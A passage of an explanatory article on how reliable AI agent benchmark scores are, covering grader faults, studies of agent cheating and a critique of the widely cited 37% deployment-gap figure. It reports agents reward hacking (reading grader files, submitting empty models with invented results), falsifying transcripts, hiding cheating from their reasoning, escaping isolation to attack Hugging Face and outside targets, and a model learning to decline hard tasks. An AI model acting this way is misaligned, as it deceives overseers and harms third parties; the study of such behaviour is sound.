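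This would be harmless if the agents' code had improved, and all four of the main agents received updates during the study. Yu, Jia and colleagues didn't measure code quality directly, so they can't rule out that it improved. They think habit is the better explanation because the reviewers put in less effort as well as approving more. But reviewers would also have less to comment on if the code were better, so fewer comments could fit either explanation.

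A company can test its own reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewers find. If a reviewer finds 20 out of 20, the company can be 95% confident that the reviewer catches at least 86% of errors like those. Warning signs include reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, and reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. The paper also recommends that reviewers not benefit from approving the work. Yu, Jia and colleagues add that teams could rotate reviewers and have someone else recheck long runs of approvals.

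### Faults in a company's own graders

If a company keeps the answers to its private test secret, a model can't have learned them in training, which is a clear advantage over a public test. But the private test's graders can still have the faults that auditors found in public benchmarks. Solution contamination can also occur, even at a company that specializes in these models. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier runs.

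Shopify encountered grader gaming when it used its syntax checks and judging models to train a model. When asked to find customers with enabled accounts, the model learned to search for the customer tag "enabled", although account status is in a different field. It also learned to explain why it couldn't help instead of attempting difficult tasks. Shopify corrected both kinds of grader, which raised the accuracy of the syntax checks from about 93% to about 99%. Training gives a model many chances to discover flaws in the graders, so an agent in an ordinary test might not find them. But a team that keeps adjusting its agent until the in-house score rises can unintentionally exploit the same flaws.

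Graders can also be too strict. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the public benchmark CORE-Bench. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were unclear, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After corrections and a change to a less restrictive scaffold, the score was 95%. Outsiders can't check a private benchmark for such errors as they can a public one, so only the company's own staff can find them. They could begin with the grader items in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist.

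### What small companies can afford

Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed worked at late-stage or mature organizations. Smaller companies may find the same methods too expensive. If three experts each label 300 conversations at ten minutes per conversation, the work takes 150 hours, or nearly four weeks of one person's time. Six of van der Maden and colleagues' 19 interviewees worked in organizations with fewer than 50 people. One interviewee remarked that "humans don't scale", and interviewees from companies of various sizes complained that experts were costly to recruit.

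Seventeen of the 19 also had trouble turning their test results into improvements, because a low score could come from the prompt, the model, the search system or a combination of these. One interviewee asked colleagues whether they would withdraw a product that scored badly, and nobody answered. Many of these products were simpler than agents, which have more parts that can fail.

Staged release also works best for companies with many customers. At a shop with 1,000 requests a month, 1% of traffic is ten requests, so collecting 300 would take two and a half years. The shop could instead let the agent draft a reply to every request and have an employee correct it before sending. It would then have 300 real cases in about nine days, each with the employee's verdict, for little more than the cost of checking them. The verdicts would be reliable only if the employee kept reading the drafts carefully,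 so the shop would need to plant a few errors among them.

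## How often agents cheat when no one asks them to

People on all sides of this debate accept that agents could cheat on public benchmarks, but they disagree about whether agents do it often enough to inflate published scores. The Berkeley group instructed its auditor, BenchJack, to cheat, so its near-perfect results are poor evidence about ordinary runs. CAISI searched ordinary transcripts and found that each kind of cheating had led to a pass in 0.1% to 4.8% of them, depending on the benchmark. Newer studies report cheating rates from 0% to 76%. Much of this spread comes from how researchers designed their tasks and what they counted, so a buyer can't simply subtract one of these rates from a score.

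### Cheating in ordinary evaluations

In an early case from 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 often hacked RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved similarly. *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, by a participant in a one-week AI safety project, later repeated part of METR's test. A judging model classified all ten of o3's runs on a task about optimizing a training program as hacks. Clearer instructions didn't help, but telling o3 more about the situation cut the number to three in ten.

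Ten runs of one task can't show how often a model cheats in general, because the same model can apparently cheat every time on one task and almost never on others. On Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, CAISI traced only three of o3's passes to cheating.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, studied five newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026). The agents had to find a hidden flag in hacking tasks, and nobody told them to cheat. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or against its rules, and the agent takes it to reach the goal by a route that the task shouldn't permit. A monitoring model read each run, and AISI estimated how much it missed by testing it on cheating that people had already found by hand.

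All five models tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the figures from AISI's chart, which come from 475 runs per model:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Each figure has a margin of error of two to three points, so the difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview is probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. The agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, and probed the evaluation software for answers. AISI treats the figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

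These are attempts, which don't necessarily affect scores. AISI's staff also read transcripts by hand for all the capability evaluations they publish, and to the best of their knowledge, no model has got away with cheating in the results they report. So even with an attempt rate of 14%, scores can be free of inflation if someone checks the runs.

Asking an agent whether it cheated isn't an adequate check. When AISI asked the models about their runs, they didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't reveal the cheating either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because it decides when to reason in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of an unauthorized action in 40% of cases.

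### When cheating makes a score unusable

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task rules out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

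METR didn't publish a percentage, but it did calculate the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first estimate puts the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The last estimate is about 24 times the first. METR doesn't consider any of the estimates robust.

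The estimates differ so much because very few tasks determine the upper end of the scale. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Suppose an agent attempts four long tasks, solves one honestly, cheats on two and fails the last. Its success rate is 25% if the evaluator counts the two cheating runs as failures, 50% if it discards them, and 75% if it counts them as successes.

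Any way of scoring a run in which the agent cheated can bias the results. Counting the run as a failure assumes that the agent couldn't have done the task honestly, which may be wrong. Discarding it removes evidence about the tasks where agents cheat most. METR's usual method of counting these runs as failures at least errs in a known direction, since it can understate ability but gives no credit for cheating that METR detects.

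METR also published a broader review of risks from the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the review found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to finish. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16% of successful runs on the hardest evaluation tasks involved cheating. This figure is more useful to a buyer than the rate of attempted cheating, because it measures how many of the passes counted in a score involved cheating. But it applies to the longest and most difficult tasks, where honest passes are rarest.

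### Tests that offer a shortcut

Other researchers build tasks that contain a shortcut and count how often agents take it. Three such tests appeared in 2026: Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, *BAITBENCH* by Prasad, Anto and colleagues, and a set of text games from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* by Roth, Samanta and colleagues.

| Test | Models | Runs per model | What counts as cheating | Rate |
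|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Hacking Benchmark | 13 | 40 single tasks and 35 chains of one to seven tasks | Any of six kinds of exploit, even if the result is correct | 0% to 13.9% |
| BAITBENCH | 7 | 180 | A final solution whose improvement comes from an illegitimate shortcut | 20.8% to 76.1%, average 57.1% |
| Text games | 12 | Five series of three games in each setting | Any planted hack in any of the three games | 8.5% to 28.5%, average 17.2% |

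The tasks in the Reward Hacking Benchmark resemble office work with data. In one task, the agent has to search a large service log for certain records and write down their identifiers. Doing this honestly takes about eight tool calls. In one run, o3 used only two, because it found a file meant for the grader that already contained the identifiers and copied them. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a model and report its accuracy. It read the program that would check its submission, saw that the program never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file in place of the model, along with invented results.

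Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 0%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate, 13.9%. If each task in a chain counts separately, every model did 180 tasks, and the highest rate corresponds to 25 of them. The rates include some runs in which the agent gained nothing. In three of the 50 flagged runs that Thaman checked by hand, the agent had only listed the contents of a folder and hadn't used the information.

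Thaman also compared two models that share a design and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mostly from examples, cheated at a rate of 0.6%, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by trial and error with rewards for success. Thaman cautions that the models differ in other ways too, but the result fits the idea that a model rewarded for passing checks learns to treat passing them as the goal.

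**BAITBENCH** places its shortcuts in the data. In one of its three tasks, the agent predicts a number for each row of a table, where many rows share a user or device. The number depends partly on measurements in the row and partly on a fixed amount for each user. An agent can work out how the measurements affect the number, which also helps with new users. Or it can average the same user's numbers from the training data, which gives an excellent score on the public test but doesn't help with new users. Prasad and colleagues therefore score each solution again on hidden data with new users.

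Two models judged whether each run involved reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8%. More than half of Kimi K2.5's runs logged no experiments, so its low rate isn't a sign of honesty. Among its runs that did log experiments, the rate was 46.8%.

Whether this counts as cheating is debatable. Half of the runs had instructions to get the best public score and no warning about shortcuts. Averaging a user's past results is also a sensible method if the same users will come back. The other half are better evidence of cheating because the agents received a rule against exploiting leaked or duplicated data, including overlap between users. The rate was 60.2% without the rule and 54.0% with it.

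The rule affected the models differently. GPT-5.4's cheating rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3 percentage points, although that could be chance. For six of the seven agents, an additional judge found signs that the agent had recognized the shortcut or questioned the method in at least 88% of the cheating runs, so ignorance doesn't explain the behavior.

BAITBENCH is unusual in measuring how much the shortcuts inflate a score. In the two prediction tasks, every solution that the judges called reward hacking did worse on the hidden data, with a typical increase in error of about 1.0, compared with about 0.01 for other solutions. The judges saw these results before deciding, so the difference doesn't independently confirm their verdicts, but it does show that the public scores were misleading.

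**The text games** include Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi. The agent gets a small file system in which Roth and colleagues have hidden, for example, the solution or a buggy copy of the game's code. Software records whether the agent opens the solution or uses the bug, so no model has to judge whether it cheated. The count still depends on what the designers chose to forbid, and an agent that opens the solution file counts as cheating even if it ignores what it read.

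How often the models cheated depended heavily on the kind of shortcut. On average, they exploited the bug in 34.8% of series and read the solution in 12.7%. In games against another agent, they read the opponent's private instructions in 17.5% of series but tried to change them in only 3.8%. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but exploited the bug in 28% of series.

A series counts as cheating if the agent cheats in any of its three games, which makes the rate higher than it would be for single games. An average of 17.2% of series could therefore mean that agents cheated in anywhere from about 6% to 17% of games. The true figure may be towards the upper end, because agents that cheated once in a separate Wordle experiment almost always cheated again in later games.

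### A published score that included copied fixes

In all of these studies, the researchers were looking for cheating. Cheating can also affect a score that a developer announces, as it did with IQuest-Coder-V1, the coding model that copied about a quarter of its correct SWE-bench answers.

The announced score was 81.4%. It would fall to about 61% if every copied answer counted as a failure, but the corrected score, published after the copying came to light, was 76.2%. This suggests that the model could fix most of the bugs whose fixes it had copied. The 5.2-point difference was still large enough to mislead a buyer, who would have chosen the weaker agent when comparing the announced score with another agent's 79%, earned without copying.

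### When agents under test acted outside the test

Two incidents in July 2026 were much more serious than a misleading score. In the first, agents in OpenAI's internal hacking evaluations attacked Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack for METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and accepted no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential details from their account.

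OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that they couldn't pass honestly because of a mistake in the setup. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the grader worked, so that they could find a general way to fool it.

The agents also wrongly believed that the grader would read their transcripts to check how they had reached the answer. At least 20% of the agents studied showed clear interest in altering their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained passages that agents had successfully falsified, though only on a small scale. Any rate in this section that depends on transcripts may therefore be too low, because reviewers can't count cheating that the transcripts don't show. But the 7% comes only from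 agents that had joined the message exchange, so it isn't a reliable estimate for ordinary benchmark runs.

The second incident happened at AISI, where agents acted against real people and organizations on the internet during a hacking evaluation from 25 to 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that staff noticed unusual data leaving their research systems. AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off some of their safety filters to find out what they could do. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts at two challenges. None of the actions succeeded, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone.

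These incidents are more informative about evaluation than about agents that handle refunds, because the agents involved had their filters off and a hacking task to complete. If an agent spends a run attacking something other than the hacking challenge it was given, the evaluator learns little about whether it can solve that challenge.

### Why the rates are so far apart

Differences between models can't explain most of the spread, because the same model gets very different rates in different tests. Four models appear in both BAITBENCH and the text games:

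| Model | BAITBENCH | Text games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 19.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest rate of the four models in one test and the second lowest in the other. GPT-5.4 cheated less than any of the other 11 models in the text games but tried to cheat more than any of the other four in AISI's evaluations. A buyer can't assume that a model's honesty on one benchmark will carry over to another.

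A large part of the explanation is that some researchers planted shortcuts on purpose. Every BAITBENCH task has a shortcut in data that the agent must study anyway. In an ordinary benchmark, many tasks may have no shortcut that an agent is likely to notice. If one task in 20 had a shortcut as tempting as BAITBENCH's, an agent that cheated on 57% of those tasks would cheat on about 3% of the whole benchmark. The auditors at Berkeley found flaws that affect every task, but an agent would have to discover them while working on something else.

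Agents also tend to cheat more when tasks are harder. Roth and colleagues made three of their games harder in five steps, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, and most models cheated more often with each step. Thaman found that models with rates near zero on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. In BAITBENCH, the rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000, probably because a larger table makes the honest method work better. In the extreme case, the task is impossible and cheating is the only way to pass. Besides the Hugging Face agents, AISI describes one whose task was unsolvable because of a setup error. It tried so persistently to reach AISI's own evaluation systems that it set off a security alert.

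One of BAITBENCH's tasks seems to contradict this. Its labels are random, so no honest method can beat a coin toss, yet it had the lowest cheating rate, 16.3%. The rate is low at least partly because the judges counted reading the test's answers as cheating only when the final solution depended on it. Agents often read the answers even though the instructions forbade it, and many of these runs would probably have counted under AISI's definition, which includes any prohibited action taken as a shortcut.

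The other comparisons also depend on how cheating is counted. CAISI counted cheating that earned a pass, AISI counted attempts, and the 16% from METR's review is a share of successful runs. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and passes 500. It tries to cheat on 100, and 20 of its passes come from cheating. Its cheating rate is 10% by AISI's method, 2% by CAISI's and 4% as a share of successful runs.

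It is less clear whether newer models cheat more. CAISI's low rates come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and METR detected its highest rate in a model from June 2026. But AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and suggests that training methods matter more. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Those flags cover more than cheating on tests, and OpenAI acknowledges that a model may behave better when it recognizes an evaluation.

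Finally, the same model's cheating rate can change with its instructions and environment. METR notes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can influence cheating. When Thaman removed the easy opportunities to cheat, for example by blocking access to the grader's files, the rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 88%, and the agents solved just as many tasks. A published rate therefore describes a model in a particular scaffold on a particular version of a benchmark.

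### What a buyer should take off a published score

The number of percentage points that cheating adds to a score is

inflation = score × share of passes gained by cheating × (1 − chance of solving those tasks honestly)

The last factor is needed because an agent that copies an answer might have solved the task without copying. For an agent that scores 80% and got 16% of its passes by cheating, the inflation is 12.8 percentage points if it could have solved none of those tasks honestly, and 6.4 points if it could have solved half.

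The rate to use is therefore the share of passes that came from cheating, measured on the same benchmark with the same model and scaffold. BAITBENCH's 57.1% is unsuitable because it depends on every task having a shortcut. AISI's 7.8% to 14.1% is also unsuitable because it includes attempts to cheat that failed or that reviewers caught.

Buyers rarely have the right figure, so they need a rough substitute. For ordinary coding tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified, CAISI's results imply that cheating inflates scores by about 0.3 points on average, and by about one point for o4-mini, the worst of the models. These numbers are lower bounds from older models, so deducting a point or two is reasonable. That isn't a safe maximum, though, because IQuest-Coder-V1 lost about five points on such tasks. For long and difficult tasks, METR's 16% is a better guide, and a cautious buyer would read an unreviewed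 score of 80% as somewhere between 67% and 80%. If independent reviewers have already read the transcripts and failed the cheating runs, as METR does, buyers don't need to deduct anything more for the cheating those reviewers caught.

These deductions are small enough that a high score still distinguishes a strong agent from a weak one. But on long tasks that nobody has reviewed, cheating alone could explain the difference between a score of 80% and one of 75%.

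Better data could replace these guesses. Developers would have to release the transcript and the submitted work for every pass, and the harness would have to store these records where the agent can't change them. Terminal-Bench's leaderboard now requires the transcripts. Independent reviewers could then read a random sample of passes. If reviewers who catch four out of five cases of cheating read 200 passes and find none, they can be 95% confident that cheating produced less than about 1.9% of all passes. For an agent that scores 80%, this means cheating raised the score by at most about 1.5 points.

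If the reviewers find cheating, the evaluator should close the shortcut and rerun each of those tasks several times to find out how many the agent can solve without cheating. Publishing three scores, with cheating runs counted as failures, counted as successes, and discarded, would also show buyers whether the choice matters. METR did this for GPT-5.6 Sol. For most of the scores companies now use to compare agents, nobody has published these figures.

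## Where the claim of a 37% deployment gap comes from

A buyer who has allowed for cheating still needs to know how much worse an agent will do on the company's own work than it did on a benchmark. Vendors' articles often put this deployment gap at 37%. The number comes from a simulation published by Amazon Web Services (AWS) in 2024, in which a single agent did worse than a team of agents on 30 software scenarios. Mehta cited the AWS report as the source for a gap between laboratory and deployment in the 2025 paper on the CLEAR framework, and later articles credited Mehta with finding one.

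### How the figure spread

*The benchmark is the demo. Production is the test*, by the outsourcing company Firstsource, calls the 37% gap the "central finding" of the CLEAR research and says the research drew on production data from AWS and other companies. The figure isn't in the abstract of Mehta's paper, and the AWS report contains no production data. Firstsource also applies the number to hospitals, describing it as the gap between a demonstration and the first month of denied insurance claims.

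Kili Technology, which sells data labeling and evaluation services, wrote in a guide to benchmarks that the CLEAR research "documented" the gap. Prefactor's *From Lab to Liability* then credited the number to "a 2026 analysis by Kili Technology" without mentioning CLEAR. Kili Technology's second guide, *Agentic AI Benchmarks Guide*, instead attributes it to "aggregated enterprise deployment data". The AI Accelerator Institute, a trade publisher, wrote that research from late 2025 "found" the gap.

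Firstsource, Kili and Prefactor each recommend the kind of remedy they sell, such as expert reviewers or monitoring software. This gives them little reason to check the figure, though it doesn't make the figure wrong.

None of these articles explains what the 37% is a percentage of, so a buyer couldn't apply the figure even if it were sound. For an agent that scores 80% on a benchmark, a drop of 37 percentage points would mean 43% in deployment, while a relative drop of 37% would mean about 50%.

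### What AWS measured

Shu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration*, tested a system in which a supervisor agent splits up the user's request and sends the parts to specialist agents. In the travel version, for example, one specialist books flights and another books hotels. In the software version, the specialists design, write, test, review and deploy code.

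The researchers wrote 30 scenarios for each of three fields: travel planning, mortgages and software development. In one travel scenario, a man from Denver wants a return flight to Rochester, Minnesota, a hotel room for the week, and an estimate of the total cost. A language model plays the traveler. A second model makes up plausible results for the agents' tool calls, so no airline or hotel is involved. GPT-4o then checks the record against a list of statements, such as that the agent searched for flights before booking one. If any statement is false, the attempt fails.

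Shu and colleagues also gave all the specialists' tools to a single agent and ran the same scenarios. Where a statement mentioned a specialist, they reworded it to fit the single agent. The table shows the results when every agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The report gives only success rates, and the brackets show the number of scenarios each rate corresponds to.

| Field | Team of agents | Single agent | Difference |
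|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 90% (27 of 30) | 60% (18 of 30) | 30 points |
| Mortgages | 90% (27 of 30) | 80% (24 of 30) | 10 points |
| Software development | 90% (27 of 30) | 53% (16 of 30) | 37 points |

The 37% comes from the last row. Shu and colleagues call it an "absolute regression of up to 37%", meaning a loss of performance. The single agent succeeded in 11 fewer software scenarios than the team. Both ran in the same simulation, and neither result measures work in a company.

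The figure is imprecise even as a comparison between a team and a single agent. With 30 scenarios on each side, the usual margin of error for the difference is about 21 points either way. The 37-point difference is also the largest of three, and the smallest is 10 points.

The same number appears twice more in the report, as the lead in percentage points that Shu and colleagues' system had over a popular open-source framework for teams of agents. Their system led by 87% to 50% in travel planning and by 77% to 40% in software development, but these comparisons used the same simulated users and tools.

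The closest thing to an outside check was a human review, in which annotators judged 90 of the simulated conversations without seeing the statements or GPT-4o's verdicts. They passed 93% of the travel conversations, 97% of the mortgage ones and 73% of the software ones, while the automatic grading passed 87%, 90% and 77%. These differences of four to seven points indicate how far the grader's verdicts departed from people's, but not how the agents would do with real customers.

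The AWS result may still interest a company deciding how to organize its agents. The team of agents succeeded more often than the single agent, but in the software version the user waited an average of 169 seconds for each of the team's replies, compared with 53 seconds for the single agent's. AWS was testing its own system, which its engineers were preparing for customers, so it had an interest in a good result for the team.

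### Other borrowed numbers in the CLEAR paper

Mehta's reference list gives the correct title for the AWS report but credits it to seven people who did not write it. The report's acknowledgments include four of them but not the other three.

Mehta makes a similar error about the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Zhu and colleagues found that faults in benchmarks can make estimates of agents' performance wrong by up to 100% in relative terms, and Kang announced the work in a 2025 blog post. Mehta dates the post to 2024 and describes the result as a misestimate of cost. Cost and performance are separate measures in CLEAR, so confusing them changes the meaning of the result.

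Several of the paper's other well-known numbers also come from earlier work or closely match it. Later articles present these numbers as facts about companies' deployed agents.

| Figure | How later articles describe it | Probable or known origin |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | Gap between benchmark scores and deployment | One agent against a team in simulated software tasks |
| 60% to 25% | Fall in consistency "under production load conditions" | One run against eight runs of the same simulated task in tau-bench |
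| 50 times | Difference in cost between business agents of similar accuracy | Two methods of solving short programming problems in HumanEval |
| 4.4 to 10.8 times | Extra cost of choosing an agent for accuracy alone | A vendor's comparison of other agents with its own |

The description of the second figure comes from the AI Accelerator Institute. Yao and colleagues' result concerned repeated runs of the same request, not heavy traffic.

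The 50-fold cost difference probably comes from Kapoor and colleagues' comparison of LATS with a simpler coding method, in a paper that Mehta cites. Mehta's own six agents range from $0.27 to $5.12 per task, a factor of only 19.

The last row of the table traces back to Aisera's *AI agent Benchmarking Framework*. Aisera, which sells agents for particular business fields, compared its own agent with agents built on three general models. On IT help desk questions, the agent built on Gemini 1.5 Pro cost 4.4 times as much as Aisera's, the one built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 8 times as much, and the one built on GPT-4o 10.8 times as much.

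Mehta cites this vendor's result but also gives the range of 4.4 to 10.8 in the abstract as a finding from CLEAR's own experiment. The costs in the paper don't produce that range. Among all pairs of Mehta's six agents, the cost ratios closest to its two ends are 4.6 and 10.6. Rounding could explain the difference between 10.6 and 10.8, but not between 4.6 and 4.4.

The abstract also describes the cheaper agents as having "comparable performance". That doesn't fit Aisera's figures, since its agent scored 82.7% and the others scored between 59% and 63%. The test was narrower than the phrase "enterprise agents" suggests. According to *Top of the CLASS*, the workshop paper on the research, a model had to choose the right workflow for a user's message but didn't have to carry it out.

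A January 2026 copy of the CLEAR paper's online record lists only the original version, dated November 18, 2025, and shows no correction. The abstract was unchanged when the paper appeared that month at AAAI, a large AI conference.

### CLEAR's own experiment

Mehta tested six agents on 300 tasks and repeated 60 of them ten times to measure consistency, but the experiment didn't measure a deployment gap. The tasks cover customer support, data analysis, process automation, software development, legal compliance, and requests that need agreement from several departments. Each has a policy to follow, a time limit, and an expected result.

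The six agents pair models with different methods for doing tasks. One uses GPT-4 and alternates between reasoning and using tools. Another, Reflexion, reviews its own attempts and tries again, on average 2.8 times per task. The Plan-Execute agent uses an expensive model to make a plan and a cheaper one for most of the work. The domain-tuned agent uses a smaller model with extra training on business material.

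Mehta breaks down the success rates of three agents by type of task. Dividing each agent's cost per task by its overall success rate gives the cost per success:

| Agent | Cost per task | Reported success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 agent | $2.87 | 72.3% | $3.97 |
| Plan-Execute agent | $1.24 | 71.9% | $1.72 |
| Domain-tuned agent | $0.27 | 70.3% | $0.38 |

A company that chose the GPT-4 agent for its two-point lead would pay about ten times as much per completed task as it would with the domain-tuned agent. The lead could easily be due to chance, because the margin of error for the difference between two such rates on 300 tasks is about seven points. If the underlying numbers are right, this comparison illustrates why cost matters.

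### Results that don't add up

There is reason to doubt the success rates. The table below breaks them down by task type for the two agents at the extremes of the previous table.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | GPT-4 agent | Domain-tuned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 60 | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| Data analysis | 50 | 69.0% | 71.0% |
| Process automation | 50 | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Software development | 60 | 73.3% | 71.7% |
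| Compliance | 40 | 65.0% | 72.5% |
| Several departments | 40 | 61.3% | 68.8% |
| Overall, as reported | 300 | 72.3% | 70.3% |
| Overall, recalculated | 300 | 70.5% | 73.4% |

The domain-tuned agent did better on five of the six types of task and trailed by 1.6 points on the sixth, software development. Yet the paper reports that it was two points behind overall. No weighting of the six types can produce that result, because the agent's overall deficit can't be larger than its deficit on software development. Weighting each type by its number of tasks puts the domain-tuned agent almost three points ahead. It also lowers the Plan-Execute agent's overall rate from 71.9% to 70.7%.

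The recalculated rates barely affect the cost comparison. The GPT-4 agent's cost per success rises to $4.07 and the domain-tuned agent's falls to $0.37. But the recalculated rates remove the trade-off between cost and accuracy that the reported rates suggest, because the cheapest of the three agents would also be the most accurate.

The consistency results are also odd. Mehta reports that the domain-tuned agent succeeded in all eight runs 72.8% of the time, which is higher than its single-run success rate of 70.3%. This is impossible if both figures cover the same tasks, because an agent can't succeed in all eight runs more often than it succeeds in a single run on average.

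One possible innocent explanation is that the 60 tasks on which Mehta measured consistency were easier than the full set of 300 on which he measured success. In that case, comparing the two figures doesn't show how much performance drops with repetition. If the recalculated rate of 73.4% is right, the two figures are compatible, but only if the agent either succeeds every time or fails every time on almost every task.

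The task suite's reliability baselines would have taken a surprising amount of work. According to the paper's appendix, every task includes a baseline from 50 "human expert executions". If this means 50 for each task, experts carried out 15,000 executions. At ten minutes each, that is 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work for one person. Many of the tasks, such as restructuring a program or negotiating between departments, would probably take longer.

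Access to the tasks and the agents' results could settle these questions. Mehta promised to release the task suite and the code, but the January 2026 copy of the paper's record has no link to either. Some of the software tasks come from companies' real code, which may be difficult to publish. The scores for each task would be enough to check the averages, and they could be published without revealing any code.

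### Experts' opinions and production results

The abstract's most important claim is that CLEAR "better predicts production success" than accuracy does. To test this, Mehta asked 15 experts to rate how ready the agents were for production. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 with CLEAR's combined score and at 0.41 with accuracy alone, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

These correlations show how well each score agrees with experts' opinions. Testing whether CLEAR predicts success in production would require scoring several agents, deploying them in companies, and comparing their scores with a result such as the share of requests they resolved correctly. Experts' ratings might predict that result well, but this would need its own evidence.

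Some agreement between the experts and CLEAR is also expected, because people who manage business software tend to care about cost, speed and security. If they mark down an expensive agent for its price, their ratings will be closer to a score that includes price than to one that leaves it out. The result supports the modest conclusion that experts consider more than accuracy when they judge an agent.

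Six agents are also too few to establish that one score is better than the other. However many experts take part, there are only six CLEAR scores to compare with their ratings. If Mehta calculated the correlations from each agent's average rating, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.98 for the 0.83 correlation and from about −0.60 to 0.92 for the 0.41 correlation.

Firstsource nonetheless uses the two correlations to argue that when an agent performs worse than expected, companies should improve their data rather than switch models. Mehta's experiment didn't compare these remedies.

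### The case for several measures without these numbers

Mehta's main recommendation is that companies should look at cost, speed, policy adherence and consistency as well as accuracy. Other work supports this better than Mehta's own results do. Kapoor and colleagues had shown a year earlier that cost matters, and the 20 repeated runs in Thinkingbox-Bench are much stronger evidence on consistency than the CLEAR results. Neither source depends on Mehta's figures.

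The research behind Aisera's comparison also supports separate measures, though the company has an interest in the outcome. Aisera's (2025) five measures are cost, latency, accuracy, stability and security, which are close to CLEAR's cost, latency, efficacy, assurance and reliability. The data came from more than 2,100 real messages between users and chatbots, and the researchers released their code and data.

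In their tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 99.8% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), while Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 78.5%. The agents based on these two models differed by only 3.5 percentage points in accuracy on the IT help desk questions, so a company that compared them on accuracy alone would have missed the much larger difference in jailbreak refusals.

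## How large the deployment gap is in studies and surveys

The 37% figure doesn't come from any real deployment, so a buyer needs other evidence about the deployment gap. The most direct evidence is about coding. In a 2026 study, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' fixes that had passed a benchmark's tests. The evidence for other office work is less direct, and the most quotable survey figures, such as the share of companies that have withdrawn an agent, don't measure the gap.

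### What a proper measurement needs

To measure the gap, a researcher would have to test one version of an agent, in one scaffold, on both the benchmark's tasks and a representative sample of a company's real tasks, using the same definition of success for both. If the model, scaffold or definition differs between the two tests, the difference in scores also reflects that change.

The difference between a model's scores on two benchmarks may not measure a deployment gap. The leaderboards of Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, list Fable 5.1 at 99.1% on a newer version of SWE-bench Pro and at 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects. The first benchmark consists of coding tasks with automatic grading, while the second consists largely of design, video and similar work that people judge. The 81-point difference therefore can't be used to predict how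 Fable 5.1 would do on a company's own code.

It helps to split the gap into two parts:

deployment gap = (automatic score − human verdict on the same work) + (human verdict on benchmark tasks − human verdict on real tasks)

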